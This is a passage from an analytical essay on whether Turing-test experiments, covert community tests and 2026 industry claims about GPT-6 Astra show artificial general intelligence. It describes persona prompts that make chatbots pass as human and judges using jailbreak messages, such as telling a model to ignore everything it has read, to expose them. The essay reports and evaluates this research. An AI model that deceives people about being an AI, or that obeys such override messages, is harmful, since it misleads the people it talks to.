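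The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score from 36 to 73 per cent without teaching it any mathematics or science. Judges picked GPT-4o as human about as often as ELIZA, although GPT-4o can write a working computer program and ELIZA can only rearrange keywords. How human a system seemed in these chats evidently depended a great deal on things other than its abilities.

Jones and Bergen argue that a model that needs a persona prompt can still pass, because every AI system needs some instructions and an uninstructed model would fail trivially by admitting to being an AI. This is a fair defense of the claim that the models passed, but their need for the prompt raises a doubt about their generality. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. A person asked to pass as a teenager would think of using slang without help, whereas in this experiment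 the researchers worked out for the models how to appear human.

### What the judges asked about

Most judges in this study made small talk, although Dennett's defence of the Turing test depends on judges who probe for weaknesses. They asked about daily activities or personal details in 61 per cent of games and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned features of a candidate's writing, such as typos, or how smoothly the conversation went.

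Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", but few did either. A jailbreak is a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it has read so far. Judges were also unusually accurate when they took ignorance as a sign of being human. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

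Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence directly. They do not think simple tricks can explain the whole result, because to win half its games a machine must seem more human than half the real people it meets. But if judges decide mainly by style, a machine can seem more human than most people without matching them at anything except style.

Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, which is also an odd sort of pass. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue that a machine should never seem more human than people do, and that a score above 50 per cent shows something is wrong with the experiment. Jones and Bergen have a better explanation. They suggest that judges compare the candidates with their own idea of a person, which a machine may fit better than a real person does. If so,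 the judges could tell GPT-4.5 from people but drew the wrong conclusion. A judge who always reversed her first impression would have identified it correctly 73 per cent of the time, and judges might learn to do this with practice and feedback.

### More time and better incentives

In the fifteen-minute test, 205 Prolific participants played 396 games. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Judges could not stop early, and the typical conversation grew from eight messages to 22, about eleven of them from the judge. The extra time did not help judges identify the human when the machine had a persona. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and Llama won 56 per cent. That difference could be due to chance, even though GPT-5 is a much more capable model.

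GPT-5 passed a fifteen-minute test with lay judges but scored only 57 per cent on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities. By their definition of AGI, passing such a test is therefore not sufficient.

Two hours of questioning would be a much harder test than the fifteen-minute chats. At the same pace, the judge could send each candidate about 88 messages instead of eleven, and would have many more chances to catch an occasional failure. The difficulty would probably come from this extra questioning rather than from the pass mark. If ten independent judges each had a 59 per cent chance of ranking the machine above a single confederate, the machine would meet Barnett's mark about 82 per cent of the time.

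Rahimov and colleagues tested how much the conditions matter by giving the same model, Llama 3.2 1B, an easy test and a harder one. The model has only about a billion parameters. In the easy test, the judge had a single two-minute chat and said whether the partner was human. In the harder test, the judge passed a short quiz on the instructions, then spoke to a person and the model side by side for five minutes. The judge and the person each earned 50 cents, plus another 50 cents if the judge was right.

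| Prompt | Correct verdicts, easy test | Correct verdicts, harder test |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions to seem human | 28 of 41 (68%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |
| Instructions to seem human | 18 of 41 (44%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |

The harder test probably did help, but the comparison has two flaws. The tests differed in length, format, quiz and pay, so nobody can tell which difference mattered. Also, every partner in the easy test was an AI, so a judge who called everyone a machine would have scored 100 per cent.

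This tiny model's success rate is the most useful result for the sufficiency argument, because nobody would call the model an AGI. When it was instructed to seem human, 23 of 41 judges took it for a human after two minutes, as did 9 of 31 judges who had five minutes and a bonus at stake. The judges could have asked harder questions, but the most common subject in the second group was the weather, despite the bonus.

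Rahimov and colleagues also cite games with no time limit in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97 per cent of the time, and they attribute this to the longer conversations. Jones and Bergen point out that older models have generally done badly in three-player tests, so the model or its prompt may explain the result just as well.

### Six tasks with words and pictures

Those experiments used only text. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, version dated September 2025) reports the nearest thing to a multimodal experiment. The project, led by Harvard neuroscientist Gabriel Kreiman's group, collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on three language tasks and three vision tasks. In 72,191 trials, 1,916 other people and ten AI judges then had to say whether an answer came from a human or a machine.

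To summarise the verdicts, Zhang and colleagues average the judges' accuracy on human answers and on machine answers:

Detectability = ½ × [P(says "human" | human) + P(says "machine" | machine)]

Detectability is 1 if a judge is always right and 0.5 if the judge guesses. Human judges correctly identified 67 per cent of the human image captions and 46 per cent of the machine ones, so detectability was (0.67 + 0.46) / 2, or about 0.57.

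| Task | Human answers recognised | Machine answers recognised | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a caption for an image | 67% | 46% | 0.57 |
| Give a word associated with another word | 58% | 47% | 0.53 |
| Hold a conversation | 66% | 47% | 0.57 |
| Name the main colour in an image | 55% | 61% | 0.58 |
| Name three things in an image | 53% | 63% | 0.58 |
| Look around an image (shown as a trail of eye movements) | 63% | 50% | 0.57 |

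Adding pictures did not make the machines much easier to identify. But the judges saw only finished answers and could not ask follow-up questions about the picture. A one-word answer such as "blue" gives a judge very little evidence of whether a person or a machine wrote it. A simple algorithm that groups an image's pixels by colour fooled judges 34 per cent of the time, and Word2Vec, a program that only places words near others with similar uses, fooled them 42 per cent of the time.

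Most of the systems are also old by the standards of late 2026, including GPT-2, GPT-3 and an early Meta chatbot called Blenderbot. Many could do only one of the six tasks. Zhang and colleagues did test one model, GPT-4o, on all six, and its detectability stayed between 0.44 and 0.56, making it a nearly perfect imitator in both words and pictures in that format. The same model lost to a real person in about four out of five of Jones and Bergen's games. The two experiments used different prompts and gave the judges different roles. Zhang's judges read an answer, while Jones and Bergen's asked questions and compared the replies with a person's.

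Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast in their own experiments. Judges who read finished conversations did little better than chance, so the researchers built a phone app in which a judge could question a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo directly. The judges were right in all ten conversations, although these averaged only two and a half exchanges and the human was pretending to be a machine in three of them. The model sometimes gave itself away by refusing a question and explaining that it was an AI. When the researchers switched to a Llama model with its safeguards turned off, judges made mistakes, though fewer as the conversation went on. Judges can identify a machine from such a refusal even if it has every ability an AGI needs.

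### Length, expertise and practice

Judges who read extracts of 3 to 24 messages from finished conversations became slightly better at recognising both people and machines as the extracts grew. In a smaller set of conversations that ran to 48 messages, the newer language models seemed somewhat less human. This is weak support for longer tests, because reading more small talk is much less informative than having time to ask harder questions.

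Results are mixed on whether expertise helps judges. Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts, who recognised machine answers more often than other judges did. They recognised human answers about as often as the others, so they were not just calling everything a machine. Jones and Bergen, however, found that people who said they knew more about language models, or used chatbots more, did no better. The likely explanation is that using a chatbot every day does not teach people how it fails. Jones and Bergen suggest that future studies use expert judges and tests lasting an hour or more.

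Zhang and colleagues told some judges after each practice trial whether they had been right, but these judges' accuracy in the test that followed improved only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

### When a program is the judge

Zhang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers (programs that learn to sort examples into two groups) to tell human answers from machine answers. Without seeing the images, a classifier recognised 72 per cent of the human captions and 83 per cent of the machine ones. This gives a detectability of about 0.78, compared with 0.57 for human judges. Classifiers also did better than people on word associations, objects and eye movements, and worse only on colours. On conversations, classifiers given single sentences did somewhat better than people given the whole exchange.

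The classifiers had an advantage because they trained on far more labelled examples than any human judge saw. When trained on only 40 examples, the caption classifier did worse than people. Classifiers also did slightly worse than people when judging conversation from a model they had not trained on.

Even so, their success shows that machine and human writing can differ even when people cannot tell them apart. An expert judge might use such a program to identify a machine by its word choice alone. That would make the test harder to pass without making it a better test of intelligence, since an artificial general intelligence might also have a recognisable way of writing. Organisers of an extended test therefore need a rule on whether judges may use software.

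Zhang and colleagues also report "minimal correlation" between how well systems imitate people and how well they score on standard performance measures. This result comes from the captioning task alone. For example, a model called GIT scored higher than one called BLIP on the standard measures, but BLIP's captions seemed more human. The standard measures compare a caption with captions that people wrote, so the result concerns two kinds of resemblance to human captions. It is not direct evidence against the sufficiency argument, because it provides little evidence about whether a system that seems human can learn a game or do a job. Zhang and colleagues state that they are not trying to measure intelligence.

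### What carries over to an extended test

*Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes three reactions to language models' results on the Turing test. Some people infer that the models show signs of intelligence, some accept that they passed but deny that they are intelligent, and others deny that they passed. On the question of AGI, the experiments support the second reaction if "the Turing test" means a short chat with a lay judge. Such a chat has a high false-pass rate, since even a very small model can fool a good share of judges. As the earlier Bayes example shows, a pass then barely changes the probability that a system is an AGI.

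The models that fooled people did so when few judges asked anything difficult. An expert with two hours could ask many difficult questions, so the experiments do not show that an extended test would have a high false-pass rate. But expert judges may not make the test reliable. If they catch machines mainly with jailbreaks, they will also fail some systems that are generally intelligent. A pass is good evidence of general intelligence only if expert judges reduce false passes much more than deserved ones.

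Organisers could instruct judges to base their decisions on what a candidate can do, and to write down which reply convinced them. The organisers could then distinguish a machine that failed to follow a new game from one given away by its writing style, such as using too many semicolons.

### An experiment that would tell

A better experiment would measure imitation and ability separately in the same systems and vary the conditions that an extended test is supposed to improve.

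1. **Choose systems in which seeming human and being able come apart.** Include small models trained hard to chat like people, strong models with no such training, and strong models with a good persona. ELIZA can serve as a check that the judges are paying attention.
2. **Measure ability openly.** Each system does a set of private tasks without pretending to be human. The tasks should include learning new games, interpreting pictures and recordings, and a job that lasts a week. The human confederates do the same tasks to provide a baseline.
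3. **Vary the test.** Use lay judges and experts on AI failures, fifteen minutes and two hours, and text alone and text with images and sound. Combining these gives eight versions.
4. **Give the people a reason to try.** Judges and confederates earn a bonus for a correct verdict, and nobody who judges a system knows its ability score.
5. **Compare the results.** For each version, find out how often systems with low ability scores pass, and how often systems with high scores do.

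With twelve systems and ten judges per system in each version, this would take 1,080 hours of judging, half of it by experts, and another 1,080 hours from confederates. That is expensive, but far less so than training a model.

If passing an extended test requires general ability, the weak but charming systems should do well in the fifteen-minute chats with lay judges and fail after two hours with experts. The able systems with good personas should do much better in the long sessions. If the weak systems still pass the hardest version, the sufficiency argument is wrong for machines that people can build. The eight versions would also show whether pictures and sound help. No experiment described here can settle that, because none let judges ask follow-up questions about an image.

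The experiment could more easily refute the claim that passing is sufficient for AGI than support it. If the organisers tested twelve low-ability systems and none passed the hardest version, the true rate at which such systems pass could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate was below 5 per cent, they would need to test 59 such systems without a single pass. The systems would also have to be properly different, since 59 versions of one chatbot would tend to fail together. The organisers would have to decide what counts as low ability, and they should publish the scores themselves so that people with different definitions of AGI can draw their own line.

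### Pantsar's unannounced newcomer

The philosopher Markus Pantsar doubts that intelligence has much to do with deceiving a judge in the first place. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, notes that some birds fool predators by acting injured, which biologists usually regard as instinct, while most developers have good reason to build AI systems that people can recognise as AI. He proposes a "community-based intelligence test" with three stages:

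1. The organisers introduce an AI system into an existing online community without telling its members.
2. The system takes part in the community's ordinary activities.
3. The organisers reveal that there has been a test and find out whether the members had noticed a machine.

In his main example, the system joins a community of mathematicians. It writes papers, sends them to people and discusses them. It passes if nobody detects it over a long period, perhaps a couple of years.

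Pantsar's test still involves some deception, because the system needs a human-looking name and email address. He distinguishes this from designing the system's messages to mislead people. The system is meant to do good mathematics, like everyone else in the community. He would not train it to lie, so it would reveal that it was a computer if a member asked. He argues that a member who asks this already suspects something, so the system has failed anyway.

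Two years of shared work would reveal much that a two-hour test misses, such as whether the system remembers last winter's discussion or learns from a referee's criticism. Members also have their own reasons to notice a colleague who contributes nothing. But an able system could still fail for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. For example, members would suspect it within a week if it sent out a sound new paper every morning. Pantsar expects members who don't know about the test to be less suspicious than ordinary judges, but this holds only if they don't expect machines to join. Members who don't know about the test also can't consent to it beforehand, which an ethics committee might not accept.

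Pantsar suggests another version that avoids part of this problem. If the AI is the only newcomer, the organisers can ask members to rate the intelligence of several colleagues, and the system passes if its rating is no lower than the others'. The raters know the work, and the system gains nothing by hiding its strengths.

Both versions test only what one community does. Pantsar accepts this because he thinks it is worth knowing whether a machine has mathematical intelligence, even if it has no other kind. To qualify as an AGI, the same system would have to join several very different communities and do well in each. The test also works only where people communicate in text, so a system could pass it in every such community without processing an image.

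## Whether experts disagree about the machines or about the word

Two people who accept the same test results may still disagree about whether a machine is an AGI. Their disagreement is factual if they expect the machine to succeed at different things, and a further test can show who is right. If they agree about everything it can do and only apply the word differently, their disagreement is verbal. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion among philosophers, gives an example of a verbal disagreement in which aliens come to Earth and introduce their favourite pastime, staring at a rock. Some people say this is not a game because it involves no choices, and others say it is one because the aliens do it for fun. Watching the aliens for longer would not settle the question, because both sides already know what the aliens do.

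The philosopher David Chalmers recommends testing whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word and seeing whether the parties can still state something they disagree about. This test can be tried on many disagreements from 2026, when several prominent people announced that AGI had arrived and others contradicted them.

### The case that AGI was already here in February

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, data science and linguistics, wrote the Comment in *Nature* that Feser and Vannacci attacked. They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", which readers quote in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* They ask for breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning)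 and depth (strong performance within each domain).

Chen and colleagues do not look for one decisive test. Erika Johnson, in the University of California's account of the Comment, describes three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
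- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make.

They argue that the best language models already meet the Turing-test and expert levels. They do not require the superhuman level, because almost everyone would fail it, yet people have general intelligence. Passing a Turing test is therefore the weakest evidence in their scheme. They conclude that AGI exists, but they do not claim that passing is sufficient for it, and they write that "no single test is definitive".

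Much of the Comment is about what general intelligence does not require. Johnson lists perfection, mastery of every subject, a mind that works like a human one, and abilities beyond the human level. Chen and colleagues also exclude speed, efficiency and profitability, which they regard as possible results of intelligence. In passages that Daily Nous and its readers quote, they deal with three further conditions:

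- **A body.** People would call an alien intelligent even if it had no body and communicated only by radio.
- **Goals of one's own.** The Oracle of Delphi, understood as something that gives accurate answers only when asked, would count as intelligent.
- **Learning from few examples.** A chess master who needed ten years to reach mastery plays as well as one who needed a single year.

In these replies, they agree that language models have no bodies, don't start projects unprompted and need far more data than a child. They deny only that these facts matter to whether a system has general intelligence. Repeating the facts therefore doesn't contradict them, and a critic would have to show why general intelligence requires the missing feature.

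Some readers of Daily Nous tried to do that. Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, and then dismiss the demand for a body as bias towards humans. If controlling one's limbs is partly a cognitive task, the radio alien is intelligent but doesn't meet their definition. Story is right about the inconsistency, though Chen and colleagues could remove it by limiting the definition to intellectual tasks.

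Will Conner suggests that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in novel situations and pursue them adaptively. Whether a system still qualifies if a user gives it its original goal is a matter of definition, because nobody disputes that users usually do. The condition also raises a factual question, which is whether a system can set itself sensible new subgoals when a plan fails. Testers can find out by giving it a week's work in which something goes wrong.

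The chess comparison is the weakest of the three replies. It works if the only issue is how well someone plays today. But the player who took ten years to learn will probably do worse at the next unfamiliar game than one who learned faster, which is why Chollet's measure counts learning efficiency. A defender could give a better, factual answer by saying that a model may learn slowly in training and quickly afterwards, as Astra did in ARC-AGI-3.

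The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by performance alone. Like Vannacci, he thinks good answers from a person are better evidence of intelligence than the same answers from a computer, because we know that the person produces them roughly as we do. When another reader asked whether excellent performance alone could ever persuade him, he replied, "No, of course not." No performance test could therefore resolve his disagreement with Chen and colleagues, which isn't about what the machines can do.

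*Turing cycles*, a post on a philosophy blog, faults the question itself because it sees human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of related abilities, so that the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran makes a similar point on Daily Nous. He accepts that people have more general intelligence than thermostats or bacteria, because people can handle many more problems. But he doubts that one can rank people against some animals and AI systems, which have different ranges of ability. If he is right, someone could know every fact about a machine, including which tasks it can do, and still have no answer to whether it is "as general as a person".

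### What 76 per cent of researchers doubted

In a well-known survey, most experts seem to take the other side. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of these, 76 per cent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI.

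The question was about making existing kinds of system bigger and training them on more data, not about whether AGI was possible or how soon it would come. A researcher who expected AGI by 2027 through some new technique could still be one of the 76 per cent.

The figure does have some bearing on Chen and colleagues' claim. Most respondents evidently did not count the models of the time as AGIs, since anyone who did would hardly have answered that more of the same was unlikely to produce one. But we can't tell from the answer whether they thought the models could do less than Chen and colleagues believe, or whether they required more of an AGI. The answer is also an opinion about the approaches of that time. Since then developers have changed how they train models and have added tools and memory, and people could argue at length, partly over words, about whether Astra is a scaled-up version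 of what existed before.

### The announcements of September

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, both led with the AGI claim. The words of Brockman, OpenAI's president, were more cautious than the headlines. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* quotes him as predicting that people would look back and date AGI to "about this time", and that "it might be about this model". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim of AGI. A few days earlier, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term"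 at best.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that OpenAI's founders once imagined a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that either Astra or the model just before or after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is largely a prediction about how people will use the word. It could come true because the models improve or because people lower their standards.

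Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, was blunter, writing on X on 6 September, "AGI has arrived." According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that another 400,000 would follow. He did not say what he meant by AGI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that when Huang also declared in March that AGI existed, he defined it as the ability to create a $1 billion company. Nobody had shown that Astra could do that. Gil Luria, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, called it "a hypothetical" until a person working with an AI model, or an AI agent on its own, builds such a business.

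Nvidia also had money at stake, since it sells the chips and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. Huang had a reason to make his statement whether or not it was true, so it adds little to the evidence.

Four days later the AGI Society, which publishes a journal and runs a conference on the subject, pointed out that neither man had specified a definition or a test. It compared Astra's published results with a long list of proposed tests, several of which had no result for Astra. For Turing's imitation game, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Some of the other tests involve tasks that no chatbot can attempt, such as the "coffee test", in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home.

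The available scores varied widely. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer, and 41.4 per cent on a test of automating office procedures with many steps. There is no fixed rule for deciding from these scores whether Astra is an artificial general intelligence. Even the definition in OpenAI's charter doesn't help, because none of the three tests measures how much of the economy's work a system can do.

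The AGI Society also pointed out that the combined abilities of several systems are not the abilities of any one of them, which holds under almost any definition of AGI. The proposed Navier–Stokes proof came from an unreleased model, so it is not evidence that Astra is an AGI.

### Three replies

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a commentary by the consultancy Forrester, quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus referred to the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces an earlier passage in which he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

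Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus had co-signed the definition of AGI as the abilities of a well-educated adult, and several of the ten tasks are closer to superintelligence. The criticism is fair, but the definition Marcus co-signed wouldn't have supported Huang's claim either, since the last published score, for GPT-5, was far below the full marks it requires.

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, had been using Astra. He told Musser that it did only things he could do on his own, though it did them faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first remark counts against AGI only if there are things Goertzel can do that Astra can't, presumably including those that need a creative spark, because a machine that could do everything he can would be an AGI by any ordinary definition.

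Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to the way current models learn and run. He thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to "devour the entire Internet" or use vast computing power on simple queries. He expects such a system to be more compact than a human being and to have read far less, but to learn and reason much better. Such a system would be well above the human level. If he required only human efficiency in learning, his condition would be close to Chollet's.

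The table lists what each party grants, what it requires and what should change its mind. Marcus has committed himself to a public test, and Maudlin has said what would not persuade him. The other entries in the last column are inferred from the conditions each party has stated.

| Party and verdict | Fact it accepts | Condition it adds | Result that should change its mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: AGI exists | Models make things up, need a great deal of data and rarely act unprompted | Breadth and depth comparable to an individual person's | Models' skills collapse on problems unlike their training data |
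| Brockman: AGI is arriving about now | People use different thresholds | The system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs | Models fail to improve with months of use |
| Huang: AGI has arrived | None stated beyond the size of the training run | In March, the ability to create a $1 billion company; in September, none | In March, repeated failure to build one; in September, nothing identifiable |
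| Marcus: not yet | GPT-5 had over half the abilities on the list he co-signed | All ten abilities; in the bet, eight of ten tasks | One system does eight of the tasks |
| Goertzel: not yet | Astra speeds up his own work | A creative spark | A model has an important new idea that nobody led it to |
| Bach: not yet | Models can answer questions after enormous training | Strong learning and reasoning from little data and computing power | A compact model learns as well from far less reading |
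| Maudlin: good answers aren't enough | Models' answers are generally good | The system produces its answers in a way similar to ours | Evidence about how a model works, not about how well it performs |

The entries in the column of accepted facts hardly conflict with one another. Chen and colleagues could accept Goertzel's report about Astra, and Marcus could accept that models win olympiad medals. Their verdicts differ mostly because they set different conditions for AGI.

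### What an agreed definition would leave open

If everyone used "AGI" to mean a single system that can do any intellectual task a well-educated adult can do, including learning new ones, several disputes would end. Huang's billion-dollar company, Oscar-standard screenplays and whether the system had a body would all be irrelevant. Maudlin, Searle and Feser could grant that a machine was an AGI in this sense and still deny that it was intelligent.

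Other disputes would continue, because the parties expect different things to happen.

**Unfamiliar problems.** Some commenters on Leiter Reports say that language models can only interpolate, or fill in between examples they have seen, not extrapolate beyond them. Another replies that the distinction is hard to draw, because training data have so many dimensions that almost any new input lies outside the examples. So part of this dispute is verbal too, but part is about what the machines can do. One commenter cites the economist Gary Smith, who asked models to draw a possum with a given number of body parts labelled. The labels often pointed to the wrong parts, such as "ear" to a foot. The commenter blames this on a lack of experience of the world, while another thinks it is an engineering fault that will probably disappear within one to three years. Their disagreement doesn't depend on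 the meaning of "AGI", and anyone can check by 2029 whether the fault has disappeared.

Ben Thompson, who interviewed Brockman for Stratechery, associates AGI with a model that learns continuously, and wonders whether it is good enough for a model to write things down. Brockman regards the method as a detail and says notes have worked "unreasonably" well. Even without the word "AGI", the factual question of whether notes can replace memory over months of work would remain.

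**Economic growth.** The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". One example he gives is asking GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. He also proposes a test that needs no definition of AGI. If investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. The growth of 10 per cent a year that some executives talk about would imply real rates near 10 per cent.

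Real rates had risen by three or four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of that to spending on data centres, but Astra added little. He also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. These market movements are evidence of what investors expect, and investors can be mistaken. They are also consistent with AGI having arrived by the agreed definition, since firms might take many years to reorganise around a system that could already do their work.

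People who agreed on a definition would still have to decide whether the evidence met it. They could disagree, for example, about which harness to use or whether a notes file is part of the system, but they would know which experiment to run next.

### A threshold chosen for a purpose

If the facts don't settle where AGI begins, perhaps people should draw the line wherever it is useful. The law does this with adulthood. Nothing happens to the brain on an eighteenth birthday that makes someone an adult, but a country needs a rule for who may vote. It may set a different age for buying alcohol, and neither age has to be the real beginning of adulthood.

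The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used AGI in this way. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, and some of those rights depended on whether AGI had arrived. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes leaked documents that set the threshold at $100 billion in profits. This threshold fails as a measure of intelligence for the same reasons as Suleyman's test, but it makes sense in an investment contract because it lets the investor earn a return before its rights run out. Fletcher and Khan still find it hazy, since it is unclear, for instance, what it means for an AI to "generate" a profit.

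In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel did so. Each company therefore stood to gain or lose depending on when the panel verified AGI, whatever the machines could do. Fletcher and Khan argue that such a threshold changes both sides' incentives even when the technology stays the same, and may reward delay or vagueness about what a system can do. By September 2026, Thompson thought the agreement no longer included the AGI definition. Separately, Elon Musk claimed in court filings against OpenAI that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI.

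Expert members would not have solved the problem of definition. Suppose 40 per cent of qualified experts use a lenient definition by which some system is an AGI, and 60 per cent use a strict one by which it isn't. They agree about everything the system can do. If the companies pick five of them at random and go by the majority, the chance that the panel declares AGI is:

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32

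Every panel member is certain of the answer, but the verdict depends on who is appointed to the panel. Examining the machine more carefully would not change that. The companies could prevent this by writing a definition of AGI into the contract and asking the panel only whether the system meets it.

Another option is to set a threshold and give it a different name. Fletcher and Khan report that Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, prefers "transformative AI", which he ties to an "Economic Turing Test". An AI agent passes the test for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI and it does the job. Transformative AI arrives when agents can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by the money involved. The test suits Mann's purpose of identifying large economic effects, but the concealment it keeps from Turing's test seems unnecessary, since an employer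 who knowingly hires a machine changes the economy just as much.

### The case that AGI is no milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) go further in their essay *AGI is not a milestone*. They argue that crossing any capability threshold will not have sudden effects, because businesses take years or decades to put a general technology to use. They contrast AGI with nuclear weapons, since nobody who saw the first nuclear explosion could doubt that the bomb worked, and its consequences followed quickly. If a company announced AGI, businesses would not know from the announcement what to buy, and governments would not know what to regulate. Defining AGI by its economic effects doesn't help either, because people could then identify it only long after the system appeared.

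Events in September fit this argument well. Nvidia's shares fell by 2 per cent on the first trading day after Huang's post, although Halperin warns that share prices reflect too many things to be a good guide. The most important decision about Astra is stronger evidence, because it did not depend on whether the model was an AGI. OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities to a small group of vetted users because it judged that the model had reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity, not because of Brockman's remarks about an AGI era.

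Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker against a system that could do AI research, because such a system might speed up the development of its successors before most businesses had adopted it. But here too the useful threshold would be a specific ability, and a system might be able to do AI research without being able to label a possum.

### Why forecasts and contracts still need a fixed test

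A forecast has to be about something that either happens or doesn't. If two people mean different things by AGI, their forecasts don't show whether they agree, even if both give it a 50 per cent chance by 2030, or one says 20 per cent and the other 80. Forecasters also need a fixed event to compare this year's estimate with last year's, and to find out afterwards whose estimates were good. They can ask when a machine will pass Barnett's two-hour test without believing that passing it will be a turning point in history.

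Contracts need a fixed test because the parties will want different answers by the time the question arises. If they have agreed on a procedure beforehand, neither side can choose a definition to suit itself. The procedure should leave as little as possible to the judgment of people who benefit from the result, and it should measure what the contract is for. An investor who wants a return can rely on audited profits, and a customer who wants office work done can specify the work and the acceptable error rate, so neither would gain anything by putting "AGI" in the contract.

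An extended Turing test has some of the qualities that a forecasting question needs. Its rules can be published years ahead, it doesn't depend on one set of questions that developers can train on, and its result is a count of votes. But as with other fixed tests, people may stop believing in it before any system passes. If that happens, forecasters should leave the old question unchanged and open a new one beside it. Changing the old rules to suit current opinion would make the date of a pass depend partly on when forecasters changed their minds.
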